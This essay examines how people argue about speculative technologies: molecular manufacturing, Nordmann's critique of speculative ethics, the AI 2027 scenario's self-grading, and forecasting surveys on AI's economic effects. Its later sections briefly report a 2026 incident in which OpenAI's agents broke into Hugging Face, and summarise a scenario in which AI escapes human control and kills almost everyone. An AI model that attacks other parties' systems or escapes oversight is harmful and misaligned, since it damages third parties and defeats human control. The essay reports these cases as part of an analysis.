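Treating the pupils' fear as a reason to doubt Drexler's machine would be an appeal to consequences. They would have been no less frightened if a chemist had found the next day that his carbon tool worked a billion times in a row. If the tool had failed every time, their fear would have been mistaken, but it would not have caused the failure. Smalley may have meant the story only as a reproach, but he put it at the end of a chemical argument, where a reader could easily take it as support for that argument.

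Drexler also accused Smalley of trying to calm the public with "false claims of impossibility", and predicted that this would fail and lead to a backlash against other scientists. The suspicion about Smalley's motives was reasonable, since he had said in 2000 that a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare the country away from nanotechnology. But wanting to calm the public would not make him wrong about the chemistry.

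Drexler also warned that in a competitive world, failing to develop molecular manufacturing would amount to "unilateral disarmament". This is true only if molecular manufacturing can work, because a country loses nothing by neglecting a weapon that can't be built. The warning is a good reason to fund an investigation, since a small chance of falling so far behind might justify the cost, but it isn't evidence about whether molecular manufacturing can work.

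| Statement | Speaker | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Fingers are too fat and sticky to place atoms | Smalley | Can anyone build it? |
| Positioning reactive molecules needs no fingers | Drexler | Can anyone build it? |
| Very few reactions would work this way | Smalley | Can anyone build it? |
| It would bring great opportunities and dangers | Drexler | What follows if it exists? |
| Neglecting it would be unilateral disarmament | Drexler | What follows if rivals build it, and what should anyone do? |
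| Talk of nanobots has scared children | Smalley | What follows if people believe in it? |
| False reassurance will cause a backlash | Drexler | What follows if people are told it is impossible? |

The claims about children and a backlash concern what people believe about the machine, so both could be true even if nobody ever builds one.

In 2004 the journal The New Atlantis observed that the two men seemed to be "talking past each other". They had not agreed on which machine they were discussing. Smalley argued against a self-replicating robot, while Drexler defended a desktop factory. To debate feasibility alone, they would have needed to agree on one machine, a specific reaction, a success rate and an experiment to measure it. For example, they could have asked whether a tip in a vacuum could add carbon to a chosen spot on a diamond a thousand times with no more than one mistake. Each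 could also have said what result would change his mind about the design.

To debate the consequences, Smalley would have had to suppose that the factory worked. He and Drexler would then have had to specify what it could make, what it cost to run and how quickly it could produce a second factory. After that, the useful experts would have been economists and people who study arms races. Such a debate might have removed some of the fear. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published a paper on the advantages of desktop factories over microscopic machines that copy themselves. If they were right, the self-copying robots that worried the pupils were one of several possible designs, and nobody needed to build them.

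### The study that Congress asked for

While Drexler and Smalley argued, Congress was deciding whether to order an investigation of molecular manufacturing. Christine Peterson, the president of the Foresight Institute, proposed a feasibility study in testimony to the House Science Committee in April 2003. The bill that the committee sent to the full House in May separated the two questions unusually clearly. The text published by the U.S. Congress called for one study of whether molecular manufacturing was technically feasible and, if so, when it might be possible on a commercial scale. It called for another study of safety, including the release of self-replicating machines into the environment. The House passed the bill by 405 votes to 19, according to the NIH's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*.

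In the final law, dated two days after the letters appeared in print, Congress asked instead whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible, as the National Research Council's *Statement of Task* records. In self-assembly, molecules settle into an ordered structure without anyone positioning them, as water does when it freezes. Manufacturers were already using it. Congress no longer asked whether anyone could build self-replicating machines, but it still addressed their consequences by asking for a study of standards for the responsible development of nanotechnology, including such machines.

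The New Atlantis reported that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, had admitted asking Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study. The group's president, Mark Modzelewski, mocked the idea of a plot. But in remarks quoted in the Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, he also said that serious scientists and Congress had no interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions", and that everyone already knew self-assembly was possible. In Nanotechnology Now (2003), Phoenix objected that people could not judge the impact of molecular manufacturing without knowing what it could do and when. According to an issue of *TNT Weekly* reposted by the Foresight Institute, even sceptics had thought it fair to give Drexler's supporters a chance to make their case.

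The National Research Council, which carried out the study, quickly answered the question in the law. It found self-assembly feasible for simple materials and devices. It expected simple self-assembly to fail for complex products, because the process has no way to correct errors and a product with more parts is more likely to have a defective one.

The council's committee then chose to consider a broader question, close to the one Congress had dropped. It found that the case for molecular manufacturing rested on accepted science, but that nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas. It noted that calculating that a structure would be stable does not show how to build it. It concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency of such systems could not be "reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding experiments that could test the theory.

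This supports neither Smalley's "never" nor Drexler's confident figures. The four things the committee could not predict include the debate's two main questions: how many reactions would work and how often they would go wrong. Drexler's supporters could still welcome the recommendation, and the Foresight Institute announced that the report "calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing". But the committee did not predict that the experiments would succeed.

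### Molecular manufacturing in 2025 and 2026

Nobody has publicly demonstrated an assembler or a desktop nanofactory, and the theory has advanced further than the experiments. In 2008 Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle published the fullest answer so far to Smalley's request for the chemistry. According to their calculations, a fairly short list of 65 reaction sequences should be enough for nine kinds of tool to build diamond and to rebuild the tools themselves. In the same year Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham who was sceptical of Drexler's larger claims, won a British grant to test ideas of this kind. His group learned to flip pairs of silicon atoms back and forth by pressing on them with a tip, but it did not build diamond.

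Progress has been greater where a tip removes atoms and ordinary chemistry adds them. The National Research Council described work from 2004 in which Australian researchers removed hydrogen atoms from a coated silicon surface and placed single phosphorus atoms in the gaps. In 2025 Silicon Quantum Computing, a Sydney company that grew out of that research, reported an 11-qubit quantum processor built from phosphorus atoms placed this way. Zyvex Labs, in Texas, has sold equipment for removing the hydrogen since 2022. The method is atomically precise and has led to products, but it patterns a surface and cannot build a solid object from chosen molecules.

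The Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies has come closer to Drexler's proposal. Its researchers fixed specially made molecules to a silicon surface and used them to pull hydrogen atoms off the tip of a microscope. As Drexler described, a positioned molecule reacts with a chosen target, though removing a hydrogen atom is about the simplest such reaction.

Other chemists have followed the route through liquids that Smalley thought unavoidable. In 2013 David Leigh's group at Manchester made a small artificial machine that moves along a molecular track and joins amino acids in a set order. It runs in an organic solvent, so it is a modest example of the waterless, enzyme-like chemistry that Smalley asked about. It takes about twelve hours to add each amino acid, whereas a ribosome adds many every second. Designing new proteins has become much easier, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize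 in Chemistry for his work on protein design. Drexler had proposed engineered proteins in 1981 as a first step towards molecular machinery, but most of today's designs serve medicine and biology, and nobody has used them for the later steps he proposed.

Some individual reactions are therefore technically possible, but the factory is still a design that nobody knows how to build. Smalley's prediction that the list of reactions would be very short fits the experiments so far, though this would be stronger evidence if many laboratories had tried to lengthen the list. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* reported in 2007 that the US government had spent about $1.4 billion a year on nanotechnology and nothing on molecular manufacturing. Public programmes in molecular manufacturing since then have been small.

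## Treating a possible technology as a coming one

Some supporters of molecular manufacturing were planning for its success before anyone had shown that it could work. By Nordmann's account, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology held that if the technology could arrive within 20 to 50 years, people had to reorganise their economies for an age of global abundance. In 2007 he collected this and similar arguments and called their shared fault *foreshortening the conditional*. A speaker begins with an "if" about a technology that may never exist, moves to a "then" about a problem that demands attention now, and ends up treating the technology as inevitable without having given any evidence for it.

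His clearest example is about ageing. It starts from a statement he accepts as true and legitimate, and ends in an accusation:

- If people ever learned to stop ageing, they would face the question of whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder.
- If you doubt that research can stop ageing within a relevant period, you are complicit in murder.

Somebody can accept the first statement and still believe that nobody will ever stop ageing. The first statement concerns a person who has a treatment and refuses to share it, while the second concerns a person who doubts that there will be one. To get from the first to the second, a speaker has to assume that the research will succeed in time to save people who would otherwise die, and that doubting it causes delay. Nordmann did not quote anyone making the accusation in these words, but he did cite Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner for research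 against ageing, who said he saw no difference between saving lives through medicine and saving them by defeating ageing.

An opponent who replies that immortality would be boring, or unfair to the poor, also skips the question of whether anyone can achieve it. Nordmann criticized such opponents as much as he criticized promoters. He thought both sides made an imagined technology more credible by arguing over its merits.

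### How the "if" disappears

The first of Nordmann's three objections is that this kind of foresight depends on credulity. His example was a 2006 *Guardian* article that reported a prediction that in thirty years people would expect to live to 110 and would routinely use brain implants. The writer asked whether this sounded far-fetched and answered that it was the most conservative of several scenarios. Nordmann complained that her only support for the prediction was that other people were predicting something stranger, and that she had not based it on the views of medical researchers or cognitive scientists.

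He also objected to the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces. Paralysed patients could use these devices to spell out words by concentrating. Their speed rose from 2 bits of information a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the minutes, a similar rate of progress might bring them to the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann answered that controlling a device through concentration and communicating a thought are different abilities, so progress in the first can't be extrapolated to the second.

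The forecast was too early but not absurd. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly had used a brain implant to produce 62 words a minute, under half the speed of conversation, with about one word in four wrong. The implant picked up her attempts to move her mouth, so Nordmann's distinction still mattered. But in 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues, also at Stanford, decoded sentences that volunteers only imagined saying, with an accuracy of up to 74 per cent. They also tested a way to protect private thoughts by having the system decode nothing until the user thinks of a password. Nordmann had used the privacy of thoughts as an example of a foreshortened conditional, and eighteen years later it was a practical design problem for a few people with implants. His objection shows that a prediction was made without good evidence,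 but not that it is false.

Nordmann was less fair to Bostrom, who wrote in 2006 that assuming AI was impossible or thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. Bostrom concluded that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann called this an inference from uncertainty to equal probability, and compared it to creationists' demand for equal treatment with biologists. But Bostrom's conclusion didn't require equal odds, because even a one-in-ten chance of human-level AI would be reason enough to consider it. Nordmann also called the prospect "incredible", but AI has advanced much further since then than that word would suggest.

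Nordmann's model of good practice was the response to global warming. Scientists and politicians first established that the trend was real, then looked for ways to slow it, and nobody asked ethicists to consider life in a world under water. Since then Tuvalu, a low-lying Pacific state, has agreed a treaty with Australia that lets up to 280 of its people move there each year. The treaty is planning for the "then", but with strong evidence for the "if". Nordmann wanted the "if" to be tested in a similar way for technologies. Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, a physicist's blog post about a meeting with him, lists his proposals. One was an academy study of whether molecular manufacturing is a real possibility, close to the study that Congress had dropped. Another was for scientists to have the courage to say in public which physically possible things engineers could actually build.

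### Whether ethical attention is scarce

Nordmann's second objection is that "ethical concern is a scarce resource and must not be squandered on incredible futures". While ethicists were discussing machines that might one day read thoughts, surgeons were already implanting electrodes for deep-brain stimulation, which can stop a tremor or lift a severe depression at the flick of a switch. This treatment raises the question of who should control a person's mood. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) repeated the point in reply to a book on nanotechnology whose editors had said it was better to raise irrelevant concerns than to be unprepared. Nordmann and Rip answered that this ignores the opportunity cost, meaning whatever else the same people could have done with their time.

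The philosopher Rebecca Roache had already replied to Nordmann in 2008. She argued that ethicists should concentrate on what is most valuable, which need not be what is current or most likely. Preparing for a severe enough outcome can be worthwhile even if it will probably never happen. Her reply is compatible with ethical attention being scarce, because scarce attention should go where it does the most good, and that may be to a remote danger.

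King, Whitaker and Jones, in *Speculative Ethics*, side with Nordmann. They treat the choice of topic as a question of justice, because people with real problems have to wait while philosophers work on imaginary ones. One of their cautionary examples is a 1999 lecture by Francis Collins, then head of the American genome institute. He imagined a clinic in 2010 where a 23-year-old would have a set of genetic tests and receive drugs chosen from the results. Medicine was not close to this by 2010, because the common genetic variants that researchers had linked to diseases turned out to predict little about any one patient. Collins had warned of obstacles, but the ones he named were ethical and practical, not scientific.

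Yet the genome project is also good evidence for Roache's view. It set aside 5 per cent of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions, and King and colleagues accept that this early work helped to produce sensible guidelines and laws, even though the expected dates were wrong. In 2008, for example, the United States banned health insurers and employers from discriminating on the basis of genetic information. Preparation is safer when it also helps with something that has already arrived, as this ban did. It was useful even without Collins's clinic, because genetic tests already existed and an insurer could misuse even a poor one.

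Sometimes people have to judge whether a technology is feasible before they can choose which ethical question to ask about it. Cryonics companies freeze people who have died, hoping that doctors will one day revive them. If revival is possible, cryonics is a very long medical procedure, and ethicists should ask whether patients can consent to a life that nobody can describe to them. If revival is impossible, cryonics is an expensive funeral, and ethicists should ask whether the companies are defrauding their customers. King and colleagues recommend working on whichever possibility is more likely, which here is that revival is impossible. That seems right for most of the effort but not all of it, because somebody who is certain that revival is impossible has no reason to ask whether the companies are storing the bodies properly.

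A related claim about AI is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI catastrophes worried more about catastrophes, but no less about bias or misinformation. Public concern therefore doesn't seem to be a fixed quantity. But ethicists' working hours and research grants are fixed, so the result doesn't refute Nordmann's point about specialists.

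### An expected-value example

Roache's point against Nordmann is that safeguards against an unlikely technology can be worth funding even if the money will probably achieve nothing. Suppose a government could spend $10 million now on safeguards against machines that read thoughts. Suppose too that misuse of such machines would do $20 billion of harm, that the safeguards would prevent half of it, and that there is a 1 per cent chance of the machines arriving while the safeguards are still useful. The expected benefit is 0.01 × 0.5 × $20 billion, or $100 million, which is ten times the cost.

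Suppose the same $10 million would prevent $150 million of harm if spent on safeguards for patients who already have brain stimulators. If the government can afford only one project, it should fund the safeguards. Nordmann and Rip had this opportunity cost in mind.

The result depends on the 1 per cent estimate. If the chance is 2 per cent, the expected benefit of the safeguards against thought-reading doubles to $200 million, and they become the better choice. The two projects are equal at 1.5 per cent. If no evidence can distinguish 1 per cent from 2, whoever picked the number has made the decision, though the multiplication makes it look like a finding. At one in 100,000, the benefit falls to $100,000 and the safeguards are a waste of money. An enthusiast could still justify them by raising the imagined harm from $20 billion to $20 trillion, which brings the benefit back to $100 million.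 The arguments that Szabo called Pascal's scams work this way.

The calculation is more useful in reverse, starting from the chance at which the safeguards would cover their cost. That chance is 0.1 per cent, so the government can ask whether the evidence puts the actual chance clearly above or below it. Astronomers can answer such a question about asteroid impacts from craters and surveys of the sky, but experts might disagree about the answer for thought-reading machines. It would then make sense to spend a little on finding out before spending $10 million on safeguards, unless the warning would come too late. Nordmann and Rip wanted more "reality checks" of this sort and complained that nobody had much incentive to carry them out.

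### Judging people unlike ourselves

The third objection is that some questions about the future make no sense. Nordmann was writing about technologies that would remake human beings, for example by making them immortal or giving them new senses. People judge such changes by values that come from their own limited lives, but the remade people might not share those values. Applying today's values to them is paternalistic, appealing to a fixed human nature assumes that there is one, and leaving the judgement to them abandons ethics altogether.

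He also doubted that anyone could say what a better humanity would be like, and asked whether a crowd of Gandhis and Martin Luther Kings would start beating each other up. He thought people avoid this difficulty by treating a person as a list of functions and improving each one separately, so that smart becomes smarter and strong becomes stronger, as a manufacturer improves a product.

Roache set this objection aside, saying that the problem arguably does not exist. The objection does seem too strong. Someone whose memory is failing knows what a better memory would be. Parents choose schools that will change their children's values, and they can do so thoughtfully without knowing who the children will become. The objection has more force against plans to change everything about a person at once. It has little bearing on most fears about AI, because losing a job or dying in an engineered epidemic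 is bad by the standards people already have.

### Exploring the future without predicting it

Nordmann did not object to thought experiments. Descartes imagined a demon that deceived him about everything in order to find out what he could know, and readers can follow his reasoning without believing in the demon. Imaginary technologies can be used in the same way. Someone who asks whether they would choose their own body and mind again may learn what they value, even if no one will ever be able to make that choice. Chalmers's case of a patient whose neurons are replaced one by one is a thought experiment of this kind.

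Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher who works on technology assessment, built on this in 2010. He argued that much of what people called speculative nanoethics was exploratory philosophy, and legitimate as such. In a later chapter, he held that speculation has a place as long as people are clear about how much they know, but that it isn't applied ethics, which is meant to guide decisions. In practice, being clear requires separating the parts of a predicted future that rest on established knowledge from those that extend a trend and those that are assumptions.

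Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation*, adds that people use imagined futures in several ways and that Nordmann's objections apply mainly to prediction. A group that explores several futures can succeed even if none of them comes true, as long as its members notice a risk or a choice they had missed. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* also defends speculation, arguing that it can raise questions nobody would otherwise ask.

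This defence depends on readers knowing whether a scenario is meant as an exploration or a forecast. Many readers will take a scenario full of dates and figures as a forecast, even if the writer calls it an exploration. Nordmann and Rip noticed the same problem with philosophers' thought experiments, which can give the public the impression that the machines in them are coming.

### Criti-hype

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, named the critics' version of this mistake "criti-hype". The critic accepts a promoter's exaggerated claim, such as that a technology will transform humanity, but calls this a disaster, and neither of them checks whether the technology works. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode with Vinsel, applies the idea to warnings that AI could fire nuclear weapons or turn everyone into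 paperclips, and suggests that people who give such warnings often have something to sell.

A more ordinary example is the American company HireVue, whose software scored job candidates on their video interviews and by 2019 was analysing their facial movements as well as their words. A critic who protested that employers could now read people's characters from their faces would have been taking HireVue's sales claims on trust. A 2019 review of research on facial expressions by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found that people's faces do not reliably show what they feel. A better complaint was that employers might be rejecting people because of a test that didn't work. HireVue announced in 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis because it added little. The first complaint calls for protecting candidates' privacy, and the second for employers to demand proof that the software works before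 they buy it.

Vinsel returned to the subject in 2024. According to *Start Where the Pain Is*, a summary from NEPC, an American education policy centre, he criticised scholars who condemn the harms of technology but choose to study the latest fashionable inventions, which few people use and which have not yet hurt anyone. His criticism applies Nordmann's complaint about scarce attention to critics of technology.

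The critics have a good defence. They can argue that HireVue's software is intrusive if it works and unfair if it doesn't, without assuming that it works. They can also study a promise without believing it, by asking who makes it and whose money it attracts, which Urueña counts as a separate and valuable use of imagined futures. Waiting for proof is also risky, as David Collingridge pointed out in 1980. People can still change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what it will do, and by the time they know, it may be too well established to change.

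Some of the promoters' claims are also true. If a critic in 2023 had repeated AI companies' warnings that their systems might learn to break into other companies' computers, it could easily have sounded like criti-hype. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Calling a warning criti-hype is a reason to check it, but someone still has to find out whether it is true.

### AI 2027 and its authors' grades

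Nordmann wrote about technologies for which almost none of the "if" had come true. For AI in 2026, part of it has, and the scenario *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, shows which part. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo founded the group after leaving OpenAI, and his co-authors included Eli Lifland, who ranks first in a forecasting competition run by the research institute RAND. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to automate first its programming and then its research. This produces superintelligence during 2027, and in one of the two endings the AI later kills almost everyone.

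The AI Futures Project could grade its own scenario because it contains many predictions for specific dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published early that year, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace.

| Condition in the scenario | Situation when the authors graded it |
|---|---|
| AI agents do useful programming on their own | Met, though the agents were unreliable |
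| The leading company earns $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | Met: OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| AI noticeably speeds up AI research | Behind the scenario |
| AI takes over all programming | Assumed: Kokotajlo's median date was 2029, Lifland's the early 2030s |
| Superintelligence follows within about a year | Assumed: Lifland expected about two years |
| People lose control of it | Assumed |

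The 65 per cent averages very different results. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, rose from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025. The actual best score reached only 74.5 per cent. METR's time horizons were either slightly ahead of the forecast or a third behind it, depending on whether the authors compared them with their model's central path or with their originally published graph, which contained an error. Some predictions also required judgement calls. In the scenario, late 2025 brought no more incidents as extreme as those in which earlier chatbots had threatened or insulted users. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and the authors were unsure whether that counted, because users had partly provoked it.

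The most important condition for the rest of the story is the speed-up of AI research, and the evidence for it was thin. In a METR trial, experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. The AI Futures Project learned of this result after writing the scenario and lowered its estimate of the starting point. In a later survey, the median estimate among Anthropic's technical staff was that AI had doubled their coding speed. But such estimates are hard to trust, because the programmers in METR's trial believed AI was making them faster while it was slowing them down. Faster coding also speeds up research by a smaller factor, because researchers still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

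The authors used the 65 per cent figure to work out new dates. In the scenario, the rise from automated programming to superintelligence begins about 21 months after publication and ends after about 33. At 65 per cent of the pace, those periods become 32 and 51 months, which puts the rise between late 2027 and the middle of 2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This arithmetic cannot show that the rise will happen, because it only changes the date. A reader who concludes that superintelligence is "running a year or two late" has assumed that it is coming. The authors did not claim that much, and expected that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be confident whether the rise would begin in 2027.

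The next condition is also hard to check. On one version of the scenario's path, AI should succeed four times out of five by the end of 2026 at programming tasks that take a person three working weeks. METR's tasks can reliably measure only up to 16 hours, far less than three weeks, so they might not show whether AI had met the condition or missed it badly.

Nordmann's argument therefore applies to only part of the debate about AI. A company's agents have already attacked another company, so the question of who should pay for the damage is no longer hypothetical. His charge of credulity still applies to anyone who infers from the success of programming agents that superintelligence is certain. The early successes should make the later steps more likely, since the scenario requires both, but how much more likely depends mostly on whether AI is really speeding up research.

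Nordmann also proposed telling reasonable extrapolations from idle ones by checking whether they underlie research that is already funded. Superintelligence passes that test in 2026, because several large companies say they are trying to build it. Nordmann wanted people to ask why they should accept such a programme and what it requires of them now. For example, residents of a town where a company plans a huge data centre can ask whether the hope of superintelligence justifies the electricity the centre will use, without first deciding whether that hope will come true. He would not have concluded that ethicists should start writing rules for a world with superintelligence.

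## Finding out what a disagreement is about

Someone who says that AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe is combining a belief about whether anyone will build the AI with a belief about what it would do. Two people can therefore give the same estimate while disagreeing about both how likely the AI is to be built and how dangerous it would be.

### One number from two beliefs

The rule for combining the two beliefs comes from elementary probability:

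P(outcome) = P(built) × P(outcome if built) + P(not built) × P(outcome if not built)

The last term is the chance that the outcome happens without the technology. It covers other causes, such as a recession if the outcome is mass unemployment. It also covers harm from failed attempts to build the technology, like the harm the CIA did while looking for a way to control minds. All the probabilities have to refer to the same technology and the same period.

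Suppose a journalist asks Ana and Ben how likely superintelligent AI is to cause a catastrophe this century. Ana thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that anyone will build it and a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe if they do, so her answer is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 per cent. Ben thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that someone will build it and about a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe if they do, so his answer is 0.95 × 0.01, or just under 1 per cent. The journalist could report that they agree, even though they disagree about both how likely the technology is to be built and how dangerous it would be.

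If a laboratory then proves that it has built the system, Ana's estimate rises from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, while Ben's barely moves. If Ben instead read something that convinced him Ana was right about the danger, his estimate would rise to 47.5 per cent. Ana's would stay at 1 per cent, because she already believed it.

Ignoring the last term keeps this example simple but can mislead. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will be able to do most office jobs by 2035. If it can, they think there is a 60 per cent chance that unemployment will exceed 10 per cent. If it can't, they put that chance at 15 per cent, since recessions happen anyway. Their overall probability of unemployment above 10 per cent is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.15, or 19.5 per cent. More than two-thirds of that comes from futures in which AI cannot do the jobs, so the 19.5 per cent is not the risk from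 AI.

### Supposing that the machine exists

The simplest way to find out which belief divides two people is to have them assume the technology can be built and see whether they still disagree. They agree on what the machine can do, what it costs and when it arrives, then each say what would follow if it existed. If their answers match, they were disagreeing about feasibility, and if their answers differ as much as before, they were disagreeing about consequences. Often they will disagree less than before but still not agree, which suggests they were disagreeing about both.

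*The Great Inflection?* is a debate of this kind between Matt Clancy, an economist, and Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher who studies AI progress. They discussed what would happen to economic growth once AI could do most of the mental work now reserved for humans. Besiroglu thought growth could accelerate enormously, and Clancy doubted it. Both assumed that such AI existed, so doubts about the engineering could not explain their disagreement. Even Besiroglu, a leading advocate of the idea, thought explosive growth was far from certain. In a 2024 paper, he and Ege Erdil put the chance of it happening by 2100 at about 50 per cent if people develop AI that can broadly replace human labour.

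The dispute over "normal technology" is partly about feasibility and partly about consequences. The AI Futures Project says that its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about whether AI will soon start improving itself. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow economic effects even if it does, so the two sides would still disagree about those effects if they agreed about self-improvement.

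This method has two weaknesses. First, someone who thinks a machine is impossible may agree to suppose that it exists but then imagine a feeble version of it, so the description needs to be detailed. Second, asking what will happen if the machine is built by 2030 is different from asking what the machine would cause. If it were built by 2030, people would probably also have invested more in computing and regulated it less, and those differences would have their own effects.

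### Doing without the disputed word

Supposing that a machine exists doesn't settle a disagreement if the two people have different machines in mind. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), Chalmers proposed a test for whether a dispute is only about a word. The parties stop using the word that seems to be causing trouble and try to restate their disagreement without it. If they find a sentence that they still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute, the dispute was about more than the word. Otherwise, it was probably only about the word.

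Chalmers used an example from the philosopher William James. A squirrel clings to a tree trunk and, as a man walks round the tree, keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. Without the phrase "go round", they can say that he passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, and that he never passes behind its back. Everyone accepts both statements, so there is nothing left to argue about.

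Suppose a programmer says that AGI has arrived and an accountant denies it. If they stop using the word "AGI", the programmer might say that a machine can now solve unfamiliar puzzles and write working software. The accountant might agree, but say that no machine can run a firm's accounts for a year without supervision. If the programmer accepts that too, the two only meant different things by "AGI". If the programmer thinks a machine could run the accounts, they have a real disagreement about feasibility, which they could test. They might also agree about what machines can do but disagree about whether accountants will lose their jobs, which is a question about consequences.

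Chalmers warned that the test can fail for very basic concepts, because there may be no plainer words to restate the dispute in. "Conscious" may express one of these concepts. If Searle and Chalmers could not say what they disagreed about without using the word, their disagreement might still be about more than its meaning. A purely verbal dispute can also matter a great deal. When OpenAI's contract with Microsoft depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, the meaning of "AGI" affected who could use the technology.

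### Five groups and three scenarios

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), many of whom work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and compare predictions, asked people to suppose that the machine existed. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people who worked at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average.

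Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI can write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human can drive.
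- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks, and can finish years of research in months or days.

An ability counted only if AI could use it as cheaply and reliably as humans do today. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation or other obstacles might delay its use. Each respondent gave a probability for each scenario. They then forecast growth and each of the other main economic measures four times, once based on everything they believed and once for each scenario, assuming it had come true.

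The table gives each group's average probability of moderate or rapid progress and its median forecasts of annual growth in the American economy. "AI experts" combines the industry and policy groups.

| Group | Moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Growth, 2025–29 | The same if progress is rapid | Growth, 2045–49 | The same if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
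| AI experts | 62% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 59% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' answers fit the probability formula, extended to three scenarios. On average they put the probability of slow progress at 38.6 per cent, moderate progress at 47.4 per cent and rapid progress at 14 per cent. Their median growth forecasts for the late 2020s were 2.0, 2.6 and 3.3 per cent in those scenarios. Weighting each forecast by the probability of its scenario gives 2.47 per cent, almost exactly their overall forecast of 2.5 per cent.

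The economists therefore resemble Ben, who thought superintelligence was coming and would probably do little harm. If they were sure that progress would be rapid, their median growth forecast for the late 2020s would rise by less than one percentage point. That is still a large change if it lasts. Karger and colleagues calculate that the economy would be 25 per cent larger in 2050 on the economists' rapid-progress forecasts than on their overall ones. But even the rapid-progress forecasts are far below the growth of 30 per cent a year that some models of advanced AI predict.

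*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter account of the survey, gives the respondents' reasons. Their disagreements were mostly about consequences. Economists who expected modest growth mostly cited slow adoption, an ageing population, political instability, and shortages of chips and electricity. Respondents with growth forecasts in the top fifth expected AI to bring scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these problems. Some also thought that in such a world the United States might no longer exist, or GDP might no longer mean much.

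### How much of the spread is disagreement

Karger and colleagues also measured how much each question contributed to the spread of forecasts. Respondents gave a central estimate of growth, a low figure that growth had a 10 per cent chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a 10 per cent chance of exceeding. They did this for growth overall and for growth under rapid progress. The researchers fitted a bell curve to each set of answers, then used the curves and each person's probability of rapid progress to work out what that person must believe about growth if progress is slow or moderate. For the economists' forecasts for 2030, they discarded the 7 per cent of cases in which this calculation gave an impossible result.

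The next step resembles a lottery. Imagine drawing a scenario at random according to the economists' combined probabilities, then an economist, then a growth rate from that economist's curve for the scenario. Repeated draws would give a wide range of growth rates. Statisticians measure such a spread by its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Karger and colleagues divided the variance in the 2030 growth forecasts into four parts:

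| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

The scenarios together account for 5.1 per cent of the variance (the last two figures were added before rounding). Most of the variance comes from individual economists' uncertainty about how fast the economy will grow, rather than from disagreement between them. Within the part that comes from disagreement, differing views about the effects of AI account for about fifty times as much variance as differing views about its progress.

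Other measures show the same pattern. In forecasts of the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, disagreement about AI's effects accounts for 39.7 per cent of the variance among economists and 61.7 per cent among AI experts. Disagreement about how rapid AI progress will be accounts for less than 1 per cent in both groups.

Economists disagree about AI's progress, despite the 0.3 per cent figure. A quarter of them gave slow progress a probability below 17 per cent, and another quarter gave it 60 per cent or more. The figure is tiny partly because most of them believe that faster progress would add little to growth. The decomposition implies that, on average, they expect rapid progress to add about one percentage point to growth in the late 2020s. Two economists whose probabilities of rapid progress differ by 10 percentage points should therefore differ by only about 0.1 points in their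 growth forecasts. If they both thought rapid progress would bring 30 per cent growth, the same difference would put their forecasts nearly three points apart.

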